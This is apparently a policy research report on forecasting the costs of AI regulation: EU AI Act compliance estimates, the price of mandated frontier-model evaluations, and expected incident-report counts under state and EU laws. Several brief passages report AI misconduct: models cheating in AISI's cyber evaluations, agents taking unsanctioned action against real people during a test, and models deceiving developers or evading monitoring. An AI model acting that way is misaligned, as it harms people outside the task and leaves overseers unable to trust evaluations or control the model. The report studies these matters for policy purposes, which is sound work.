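According to *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews draft assessments, gave the AI Act's draft assessment a negative opinion. Voss attributes the rejection to high predicted costs, particularly for small companies and startups.

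The omitted QMS costs could roughly equal or exceed CEPS's entire compliance estimate for 2025. Suppose the study's 39,000 high-risk systems come from 19,500 providers with two systems each, and that one provider in five has no QMS. A new QMS costs about €180,000 to €293,000, excluding the paperwork for individual products, so those 3,900 providers would spend €700 million to €1.1 billion setting them up. The number of systems per provider and the share without a QMS are both invented, but the Commission had no better numbers with which to rule out such a cost.

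A different model of a small company's costs shows how much the method matters. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, in *The AI Act*, modelled an AI provider with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and €3.4 million in research and development spending. They calculated its costs in four ways:

| Method | Total cost | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the 2021 study's percentage to revenue | €3,977,779 | 70.6 |
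| Apply it to research and development spending | €610,947 | 10.8 |
| Add up software subscriptions and compliance tasks | €301,200 | 2.75 |
| The same, with help from publicly supported innovation centres | €229,444 | 2.02 |

At €4 million, the work would occupy almost half the company's staff, which is hard to believe. Revenue pays for customer support, sales and much else that has little to do with documenting an AI system. The same problem affects the EU-wide totals, because the market forecasts behind them include professional services, and one includes hardware. Pellegrino and colleagues tested their approach with several small companies but call for research to validate it. Their totals also exclude the cost of risk management.

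### What share of systems is high-risk

Mueller told WIRED that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". The Commission assumed 5 to 15 percent, reasoning that high-risk uses were exceptional and so should make up no more than that share of all applications. It acknowledged that legislators had not yet decided the list of high-risk uses. The CEPS study also assumed its figure of 10 percent and stated that the actual proportion was unknown.

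A later study of real systems suggests a higher share. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI examined 106 AI systems used in companies and judged 18 percent to be high-risk and 42 percent to be low-risk. It could not clearly classify the remaining 40 percent, so the high-risk share of the sample could be as high as 58 percent. The sample was not random, and appliedAI used the draft law, before legislators exempted some systems in the listed areas. The study is therefore better evidence that systems are hard to classify than of the true share.

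Each share below uses the study's higher investment projection for 2025 and its 36 percent deduction:

| High-risk share | Compliance cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 5% (Commission, low) | €363 million |
| 10% (CEPS) | €726 million |
| 15% (Commission, high) | €1.1 billion |
| 18% (appliedAI, clear cases) | €1.3 billion |
| 35% (Center, by sector) | €2.5 billion |
| 58% (appliedAI, with all unclear cases) | €4.2 billion |

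Even the highest of these shares gives much less than the Center's €10.9 billion.

The share of AI systems classed as high-risk was still uncertain in 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explained new Commission publications on classification in May, and IT Brief UK reported that the draft guidelines were not binding and that the high-risk boundary could still change. In 2022, Voss had asked whether legislators should remove some high-risk areas if the Act turned out to cover more systems than the Commission had stated.

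Companies can also change the share. Some told Renda and colleagues that they might stop making regulated systems to avoid the expense. Compliance spending would then be lower than forecast, but customers would lose products they might have wanted.

### Baseline error

The business-as-usual deduction is an estimate of the baseline, and a mistake in the baseline can make a forecast wrong even when the unit cost is right. Harrington and colleagues give the example of the US acid rain programme, whose cost forecasts did not account for about two million tons of sulfur dioxide reductions that railroad deregulation and other changes would have brought about without the programme. Cheaper rail transport made it easier for power plants to burn low-sulfur coal from distant mines. Since they would have done so anyway, the cost of those reductions was not part of the cost of the rule.

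Suppose a forecaster expects a rule to remove 10 million tons of pollution at $200 a ton, or $2 billion in total. If two million tons would have disappeared anyway, the rule removes only eight million and costs $1.6 billion. The cost and benefit forecasts are then both 25 percent too high, even though the $200 was correct. Harrington and colleagues found this kind of baseline error in OSHA's 1972 asbestos rule, where the agency had misjudged how much asbestos workers were exposed to. Every baseline error in their sample made the forecast too high, but they note that such errors could also make a forecast too low.

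Renda and colleagues had no direct data on how many AI companies already kept the required records or did the required tests, so they ranked industries by how intensively each used data. They assumed that IT, the most data-intensive industry, could avoid half of the compliance cost, and they gave other industries deductions in proportion to their scores. Transport scored about 11 percent as high as IT, so its deduction was 5.6 percent. They also assumed that other industries would gradually catch up with IT, which raised the average deduction from about 9 percent in 2020 to 36 percent in 2025.

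Much of that increase doesn't really belong in the baseline, because it comes from companies learning to comply with the law. Renda and colleagues expected companies to become familiar with the new requirements, and placed the largest increase in preparedness in the year after the law took effect. Companies' unit costs fall only after they start complying, so a delay to the law should delay the savings too. If the deduction stays at 9 percent, CEPS's estimate of compliance costs for 2025 rises from €726 million to about €1.04 billion.

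The Commission thought the true deduction for high-risk systems would be larger than average, because public suspicion would make companies take extra care with them. This is plausible for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, but the impact assessment has no data on how much of the required work such companies already did.

The long delay has made it harder to observe what companies would spend without the Act. If a company began documenting its systems in 2025 because of the Act, its spending will change little when the duties begin in December 2027. Someone who compares its spending just before and after that date may wrongly conclude that the law cost almost nothing.

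### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Nobody has measured the cost of complying with the high-risk requirements, because they don't yet apply. The newer figures are also forecasts, and some date from 2021.

The most prominent estimate came from Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, who was asking for a postponement and lighter rules for makers of machines and medical devices. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* estimates that a company with 50 workers could face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 and then up to €150,000 a year.

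Her €320,000 comes from the 2021 study, which estimated first-year costs of up to €319,000 for a 50-person company without a QMS. That figure already includes €71,400 of running costs. It also seems to be the wrong one for these companies, because makers of machines and medical devices that need outside approval generally have a QMS. For a 50-person company with a QMS, the study estimated €159,000 to €202,000.

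The €600,000 comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association. Bonefeld-Dahl's footnote lists €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These add up to €600,000, but half of that is an annual cost rather than an initial one. The €300,000 also equals the other two amounts combined, so she may have counted them twice.

She also cites a DIGITALEUROPE estimate that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year, but her article does not explain the calculation. The number matches the 2021 study's higher global estimate for 2025. The corresponding EU estimate was €726 million. The match could be a coincidence, but anyone who wants to use the €3.3 billion figure should check it first.

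The €31 billion in her headline appears nowhere else in the article and has no footnote. It matches the Center's 2021 total, and her warnings that compliance could reduce AI investment by 20 percent and take up to 40 percent of a small company's profits also resemble the Center's. The Center's figure was apparently still in use more than four years after CEPS explained what was wrong with it.

| Figure | Where it came from | Type |
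|---|---|---|
| €29,277 per system | Task times and wages, 2021 study | Forecast |
| €6,000–7,000 per system | Commission's reduction of that figure | Forecast |
| €193,000–330,050 for a QMS and one product | Mostly one expert on medical devices, 2021 study | Forecast |
| €31 billion over five years | Center's calculation from the 2021 study | Forecast |
| €320,000 for 50 workers | 2021 study, company without a QMS | Forecast |
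| €600,000 for 50 workers | German AI Association, 2025 | Forecast |
| €3.3 billion a year | DIGITALEUROPE, method not shown | Forecast |

At least five of the seven figures come from the 2021 study, so they are not independent evidence of high costs. Other recent critics give no figure. For example, *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) refers to "significant compliance costs" for American companies but does not estimate them.

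The closest evidence to measured spending comes from a different law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Renda and colleagues cite a 2013 forecast that data protection reform would cost an average small or medium-sized company €3,000 to €7,200 a year. After the GDPR took effect, 40 percent of such companies in a survey cited by the Commission reported spending more than €10,000 in the first year, and 16 percent reported spending more than €50,000. These answers suggest that an estimate of annual costs can badly understate what a small company has to spend in the first year. They don't prove the forecast wrong, because first-year spending includes set-up costs.

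Even a good survey of spending under the AI Act would miss some of the cost. A UK government evidence report notes that the 2021 study calculated only compliance costs, not wider effects such as higher consumer prices. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off its safety barriers. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at what the Act would require, so its compliance spending on the camera would be close to zero.

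## Estimating the cost of a duty to evaluate frontier models

The forecasts for the AI Act's high-risk systems mostly covered documents, procedures and staff. Rules for frontier models can also include an evaluation mandate, which is a legal duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, such as the ability to break into computer networks.

Some published prices for such tests are very low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than earlier versions and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168.

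The $168 covered only the use of the model. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. A forecaster who used $168 as the cost of each mandated evaluation would leave out nearly all of the expense.

The closest thing to a published total comes from Cottier's talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, which put the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". Cottier showed no calculation and did not say whether he meant one developer or the whole field, so a forecaster has to build the figure from its parts.

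### Model usage

Evaluators give a model many tasks and usually run each one several times, so

**usage cost = tasks × runs per task × average cost per run**

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs limited to 50 million tokens each cost about $10 on average, with a maximum below $60. At that average, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000.

The repeats are necessary because models succeed inconsistently. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier network, The Last Ones, the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30 percent, a single run would have had a 70 percent chance of missing the capability, compared with about 3 percent for ten runs.

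The token limit on each run also affects the cost and the result. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. A mandate only to "test for hacking ability" would permit either limit, although the higher one allows 25 times as many tokens.

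Prices vary even more across benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the cost of one complete run through each of these:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 science tasks | $0.19–77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4–1,600 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | $7.80–2,829 |
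| MLE-bench | 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

Much of the variation in cost within a benchmark comes from the price of the model and the software that runs it. On one web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and software scored 40 percent for $1,577 and another scored 42 percent for $171, so a high cost is poor evidence that a test was thorough.

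Kapoor and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Running every test eight times would raise that to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. A duty to test throughout training would cost much more than a duty to test at release. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a software benchmark cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes.

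### Building tests and paying specialists

A forecaster has to assume a team size and a salary to convert AISI's five months into a dollar cost. If five people worked full time on Zero Energy, at the $270,000 a year that the Congressional Budget Office allowed for one extra employee at the federal standards institute, construction would cost about $560,000. Suppose also that four people spend a month testing each model and analysing the results, and that usage consists of the 1,000 short runs above plus 12 runs on the network. The cost per model then depends on how many models the network can be used to test before it becomes too easy.

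| Cost per model | Network tests ten models | Network tests two models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of construction | $56,250 | $281,250 |
| Staff to run and analyse tests | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Model usage | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $158,250 | $383,250 |

The team sizes are invented, a government salary is probably too low to hire a specialist whom AI companies also want, and the total excludes the cost of writing the 100 shorter tasks. Even so, model usage is only 3 to 8 percent of the estimated total.

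Two models may be a more accurate estimate than ten. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run the first time AISI tested them on it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected it to last a lot longer. A network that a model always defeats can't be used to measure how much stronger the next model is. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) described frontier models becoming too capable for hacking benchmarks in general.

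Other staff costs are easy to overlook. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared them with human experts on research engineering problems. The experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, for a total of up to 568 hours of skilled work. Evaluators also have to check how a model got its score, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Outside evaluators and secure access

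Some proposals would require developers to bring in outside reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which would take more work than letting someone run a benchmark. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) expects reviews of this general kind to require reviewers' fees, internal resources, and employees' and managers' time. A company may also review itself first to fix problems before the outside review.

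Fees will depend partly on how many evaluators qualify. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. Illinois will require auditors to have no financial interest in the developer. If only a few competent firms meet that condition, they will be able to charge more than a forecaster would estimate from the hours of work.

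Secure access is expensive because evaluators often need a more dangerous version of the model than the public gets. AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. It has also disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October 2026 AISI described security changes to its testing environment and said that work remained. A forecast based on what evaluators spent before that incident would leave out the cost of these precautions.

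### Delay to release

A delay could cost more than all the other items together. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports industry insiders' view that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. That suggests that companies put a high value on speed, but it doesn't give a price per day. A simple estimate is

**cost of delay = days of delay × profit lost per day**

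If a new model would add $2 million a day in revenue, half of it profit, a two-week delay would cost $14 million. Even a half-day delay would cost $500,000, more than the $383,250 in the table. The true loss would be smaller if customers bought two weeks later, and larger if they signed up with a competitor.

Testing delays a release only if everything else is ready first. According to Constantin's account of the Zero Energy results, AISI finished four days of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Given those dates, the tests probably delayed the launch very little. A law requiring OpenAI to wait for the published report might have added about two weeks, unless AISI had written the report faster. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a rule requires a finished test, a report or a regulator's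 approval before release.

Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation time from weeks to hours with software that runs tests on hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, but this doesn't shorten the time evaluators need to build a test.

### How much of this is new spending

SB 53's sponsors were describing a duty to disclose when they called its demands minimal compared with voluntary practice. The California Senate Rules Committee quotes them as saying that the bill requires transparency about a company's approach and does not prescribe technical standards. Singer and colleagues likewise describe the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management. A mandate that specified tests, repeats and token limits would need a separate cost estimate.

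On disclosure, the sponsors' claim looks right for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI rates its own models' cyber capability and gave AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra before release. An outside security company, Irregular, has also assessed GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor on three sets of hacking tests. AISI has tested models from both companies before release since at least 2024 and, by its own count, covered more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years of research. Anthropic already holds an outside security certification. Publishing a summary of this work would add little to its cost.

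Some of the delay may also be voluntary. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. If they would have paused anyway, a later rule requiring a pause of the same length adds no cost for them.

This evidence is mostly about two companies and one kind of danger, so we can infer little from it about xAI's or Meta's baseline, or about tests for biological weapons. It also includes tests that AISI now does at public expense. If a US law required developers to hire private firms for those tests, the developers' costs would rise, though society's total spending might barely change.

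The added cost would be much higher for a new entrant. If adequate testing costs $3 million a year, an established developer that already does 90 percent of it would spend another $300,000. A company with no test team would spend the full $3 million, probably out of much lower revenue. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* similarly notes that some costs of an outside review stay the same however narrow the review is, so they weigh most on small companies. California's revenue threshold avoids much of this problem.

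A new entrant can save money by using the testing software that AISI gives away, which is much of what it has, and by skipping the newest tests if its model is some way behind the frontier. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy network, so that network can still measure models of about that strength. But AISI keeps some of its cyber tasks private, so an entrant can't borrow those.

### Why unit costs often come out too high

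Regulators have often overestimated unit costs because they did not foresee better technology. The acid rain programme is the best-known case. Forecasters expected scrubbers, which clean sulfur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust, to remove 80 to 85 percent of it and to work about 85 percent of the time. According to Harrington and colleagues, typical scrubbers removed about 95 percent and worked more than 95 percent of the time. For a plant that keeps burning coal when its scrubber breaks down, the share removed is

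**forecast: 0.80 to 0.85 × 0.85 = 68 to 72 percent**

**outcome: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90 percent**

The same equipment therefore removed 25 to 33 percent more sulfur dioxide, which lowers the cost per ton by 20 to 25 percent if spending stays the same. Plants also found that some older boilers could burn a mixture with up to 40 percent low-sulfur coal, whereas forecasters had assumed 5 percent.

Even with these improvements, the programme still had substantial costs. The forecast most relevant to the law put the cost of removing one more ton in the first phase at $199 to $226. A later study put it at $180, which is 10 to 20 percent lower. Total spending in that phase was about as forecast.

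Simple changes can have much larger effects. Before regulators set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers took steps to avoid the problem and destroyed only three.

Another cause is that forecasters estimate the maximum when the reader wants the average. US pollution laws often require an agency to base a standard on the best available technology, so the agency estimates the cost of a method it knows will work. Companies can use any method that meets the standard and will choose the agency's only if it is the cheapest, so the agency's estimate is a maximum. A forecaster could do the same with AI tests by assuming that every run costs AISI's maximum of $60. The 1,000 runs would then come to $60,000, whereas the average price implies $10,000.

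Agencies also get much of their data from the companies they regulate, or from consultants who hire those companies' former employees. In 1994 the industry estimated that California's low-emission vehicle standards would add $788 to the cost of each vehicle, while the state's air regulator estimated $114. The regulator's later survey found $83. Frontier developers know far more than anyone else about what it costs to evaluate their models, so a government that asks them for cost figures should also ask for hours, tasks and token limits that someone else can check.

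Finally, companies tend to challenge only the errors that hurt them. In a hypothetical set of 100 forecasts for rules that will each really cost $1 million, 30 forecasts are $0.5 million, 40 are $1 million and 30 are $1.5 million, so the average is exactly right. Companies complain only about the low ones, and the agency corrects 20 of them to $1 million. The average rises to $1.1 million, and overestimates outnumber underestimates by three to one, although the agency's analysts had no bias. CCIA's letter about the 333 hours was a complaint of this sort, and a trade association would have had no reason to write if the true figure had been 100 hours.

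### When the savings don't arrive

Forecasts can also assume new technology that an industry does not adopt. When OSHA limited workers' exposure to lead in 1978, it expected smelters to switch to processes that released less lead. The only US smelter to use one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process was still "on the horizon" in 1995. Employers relied on respirators and hygiene instead, and spent only $20 million on equipment, compared with a forecast of $150 million. So the forecast of total cost was much too high even though the industry never adopted the cheaper technology. Workers got some protection, but in 1994 the air in the plants still contained more lead than the rule allowed.

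AI developers could respond to a vague mandate in a similar way. If the law doesn't say how hard the tests must be, a developer can run an old benchmark at a low token limit for a few hundred dollars. Spending would be far below the forecast, and the regulator would learn very little about the model.

US vehicle inspections, the usual example of a programme that cost more than forecast, cost only slightly more per vehicle than EPA expected, according to the case description by Harrington and colleagues. Their discussion nevertheless says that EPA substantially underestimated the costs. EPA's larger error was in forecasting results. Repairs reduced emissions much less than it expected, so each ton of pollution removed cost a lot more. An evaluation can likewise stay within its budget but miss the capability it was meant to find.

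Forecasters can also underestimate a total by always choosing the cheapest of several uncertain prices for each component, because the cheapest prices are more likely to be underestimates. Harrington and colleagues describe this effect in government projects. An evaluation forecast would have the same problem if it combined the lowest published price per run with the lowest salary and the shortest construction time.

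### Which way evaluation costs will move

A given test gets cheaper quickly. The median solve on Zero Energy cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, and cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, a price drop of about 60 percent. Cottier says the price of a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. But a mandate for frontier models applies to the newest model, and the evaluator has to find out what it can do that earlier models couldn't.

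That requires longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the tokens an AI agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. AISI had earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If both patterns continue, the tokens needed for a task at the limit of a model's ability grow each year by a factor of

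**2^(12 ÷ 4.7) = 5.9, or 5.9^0.7 = 3.5 at the lower power**

The $12,000 of usage in the earlier example would grow to about $140,000 to $410,000 after two years if the price per token and the number of runs stayed the same. Cheaper tokens would lower those figures. Even $410,000 is less than the $540,000 a year for two specialists at the government rate, so staff would remain a major cost for some time.

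Shortcuts save less computing on tests of agents than on simpler tests. On benchmarks where a model just answers questions, evaluators can cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the best reduction at 2 to 3.5 times, which would offset about a year of growth at most. AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, which should also save some money. Automating the work of building tests and reading transcripts could save more, because most of the money goes to those tasks.

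Whether the cost per model rises or falls therefore depends on the wording of the mandate. If the law names particular tests, the cost per model should fall each year, but the results will become less useful as models learn to pass all the tests. If the law requires tests that are hard enough for the newest models, the cost per model will probably rise for the leading developers. Companies some months behind them can use tests that others have already built, so their cost may fall.

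Loss-of-control tests, which try to measure whether a model would undermine human oversight, need a separate and much wider cost range. Cotra writes that no settled methods for them exist. Until evaluators agree on what the tests should be, forecasters can't extrapolate their cost from past prices.

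## Predicting how many incidents will be reported

The number of incidents is harder to forecast than the number of models developers will release and test, because developers plan those and can be asked about them. To forecast the cost of a duty to report incidents, a forecaster has to predict how often things will go wrong, how often the developer will notice, and how many of those events the law covers. Two earlier forecasts of this kind, for cyber incidents at US public companies and data breaches in the Netherlands, were both roughly ten times too high at first.

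### From event to report

A regulator receives a report only if an incident occurs, the developer detects it, it meets the legal definition and the developer files. So

**reports = incidents × share detected × share meeting the definition × share filed**

In this invented example, every forecast on the right-hand side is too high by a modest amount:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 200 | 150 |
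| Share detected | 80% | 60% |
| Share of those meeting the definition | 20% | 15% |
| Share of those filed | 100% | 75% |
| Reports | 32 | 10 |

Each outcome is 25 percent below its forecast, so Harrington and colleagues would have counted all four forecasts as accurate. But the number of reports is 68 percent below the forecast.

Such errors may well be in the same direction instead of cancelling out, because a company that monitors its models poorly probably also has weak procedures for filing reports. A forecast that every company will file can only err by being too high.

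### What the AI rules count as an incident

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, modifies or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
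- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

Every category except the last requires actual harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and no injury follows, the developer has nothing to report under the first category. For the second, it is unclear whether the actual harm must also exceed the law's catastrophic risk threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A forecaster who assumes it must will expect almost no reports of this kind.

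The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same four kinds of incident. Illinois has four similar categories, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The three laws differ more in when the reporting period starts. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, so they can investigate a suspicious event for two weeks and may conclude that it didn't qualify. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Some of those reports will turn out to be false alarms, so the same events could produce a higher count in those states than in California.

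The EU's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report such incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

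| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed for a report | One, in some cases | One, in some cases | One, in some cases | One |
| Reportable without physical harm | Deception that raises catastrophic risk | Same as California | Similar to California | Breach of rights laws; under the code, serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
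| Duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 or 2028 | August 2025 |

The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is uncertain. The Act takes effect in 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in January 2028.

The 2026 hack involving OpenAI would count under some of these definitions but not others. California's SB 53 did not apply to it, according to Pho's article. Since that law covers any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, the hack presumably caused neither. New York's definition is the same and Illinois's is close to it, so a similar hack in 2028 would probably go unreported in all three states. The 2026 hack would count under the AI Act if it seriously harmed property or broke a law protecting fundamental rights, which could include data protection law if the hack exposed personal data. A signatory to the code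 would have to report it within five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach.

New York's original bill would probably have covered it too. Willkie (2025) describes that bill's "safety incident" as including any incident that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Legislators replaced that wording with California's, so New York should now receive far fewer reports than someone would have forecast from the 2025 text.

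### Cyber incidents at US public companies

Since December 18, 2023, US public companies have had to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. They file under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) forecast 200 such filings a year, taking nine hours each.

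| Period since the rule took effect | Filings forecast | Companies that filed |
|---|---|---|
| About the first 100 days | 55 | 11 |
| To February 11, 2025 | 231 | 26 |
| To May 21, 2026 | 485 | 29 |

The first two counts come from the law firm Debevoise (2024) and its later figures in *Cyber Disclosure* (2025). The third also comes from Debevoise, as reported in ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker 2026* (2026).

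The comparison slightly overstates the SEC's error, because one company can make several filings about an incident. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) cites a study that found 75 disclosures from 48 companies. At that ratio, 26 companies would have made about 41 filings, which is still less than a fifth of the 231 forecast.

Part of the gap arose because companies used a different item on the same form. In May 2024 a senior SEC official said that companies should use Item 1.05 only for material incidents. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) found that companies then began to disclose other incidents under Item 8.01, which is voluntary. By February 2025, 28 companies had done so, but even adding all of them to the 26 gives only 54. NYU's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* notes that others described incidents under Item 7.01 or in quarterly and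 annual reports. The official's statement can't explain the low count before May 2024, when companies were filing at a rate of about 40 a year.

The materiality test is probably a bigger reason. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, most incidents that companies first reported voluntarily were never later found to be material. But companies make that judgement themselves, and some may have set the threshold too high. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer filings than might have been expected given the growing risk of ransomware and other attacks.

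The forecast had little basis. In a footnote, the SEC attributes its filing numbers to a three-year average of past filings, but that average alone can't have produced a figure for an item that did not yet exist. The SEC also simplified the disclosure before making the rule final and cut its paperwork estimate from ten hours to nine, but it left its forecast of 200 filings unchanged. A company worried about the paperwork would have learned something from the hours estimate, but the filing forecast would have badly misled an investor who wanted to know how many incidents would come to light.

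### Data breaches in the Netherlands

The Netherlands required organisations to report serious data breaches from January 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. The forecast appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Wet bescherming persoonsgegevens en de Telecommunicatiewet* (2013), a memorandum in which the government explained the bill to the lower house of parliament. It estimated that the law would cover about 131,000 organisations, and assumed that half of them would have to report a breach each year:

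**131,000 × 50% ≈ 66,000 reports a year**

The regulator received 5,693 reports in 2016, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2017), a letter from the responsible minister. The forecast was nearly 12 times that number.

The government had warned that it had to work with assumptions because the duty was new. It knew that breaches were common but had no data to support the 50 percent. It also could not predict how many minor breaches would fall outside the definition. The number covered by the duty was much less of a problem. Computable's *Meldplicht datalekken* (2016) reports that in October 2016 the regulator's vice-chair, Wilbert Tomesen, put it at 135,000 and said that the 3,400 reports received so far were not yet an overwhelming number.

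Many organisations probably didn't know about the duty to report breaches. The regulator received 2,317 reports in the first quarter of 2017, a rate of about 9,300 a year, which was 63 percent higher than in 2016. The minister attributed the rise partly to greater awareness. Unless breaches had become 63 percent more common within months, some organisations had failed to detect or report them in 2016.

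The government also expected the regulator to issue about ten fines a year under the new duty. By the end of May 2017, the regulator had issued none.

### A forecast without an outcome

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published a much larger forecast for critical infrastructure. In its April 2024 proposed rule, it estimated that about 316,000 covered organisations would submit about 210,500 reports through 2033, or two for every three organisations. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule, and there is no published count of reports to compare with the forecast.

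The SEC and Dutch cases suggest that the number of reported incidents could be far lower than CISA forecast. But two cases are too few to justify dividing the forecast by ten, and CISA proposed a different test for what must be reported, under which companies would have to report substantial cyber incidents whether or not investors would consider them material.

### Reports under the AI rules so far

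California has published no count of incident reports under SB 53. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through a confidential portal, linked from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law exempts developers' reports from public records requests, so journalists can't obtain a count that way.

The Office's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents the Office has reviewed, so any count in it may differ from the number developers reported. The Office must review developers' reports but could have a backlog, and it can also choose to review reports from the public. Urgent cases might be missing too, because developers send 24-hour warnings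 about imminent threats to an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be the Office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) interprets New York's nearly identical provision as also requiring a report to the state's AI office. If a California developer interprets the law differently, reports of the most serious incidents may never reach the Office.

New York's first summary is not due until January 2028. The European Commission does not appear to have published a count of serious incidents reported under the AI Act, although the reporting duty has applied since August 2025.

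A forecast of zero to five reports from developers seems reasonable for California's first year of reporting, because only about five to 15 developers are covered and three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. This forecast is a judgement, and the fourth kind could raise the number as developers find more cases of models evading their monitoring. Singer and colleagues expect AI incidents to become more frequent and consequential.

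### How to interpret a low count

A count of zero would be weak evidence that frontier AI is safe, even if every developer complied. Suppose reportable incidents happen independently, at an average of two a year. The chance of a year with none is

**e^−2 ≈ 0.14, or about one year in seven**

A low count can also result from a problem at any later stage of the chain. Other evidence can help to tell these apart:

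| Reason for a low count | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Few incidents | Journalists, researchers and the public also find few |
| Narrow definition | Many known incidents fall outside the law |
| Poor detection | Outsiders often discover incidents before the developer does |
| Non-reporting | Someone finds incidents that met the definition but that nobody filed |

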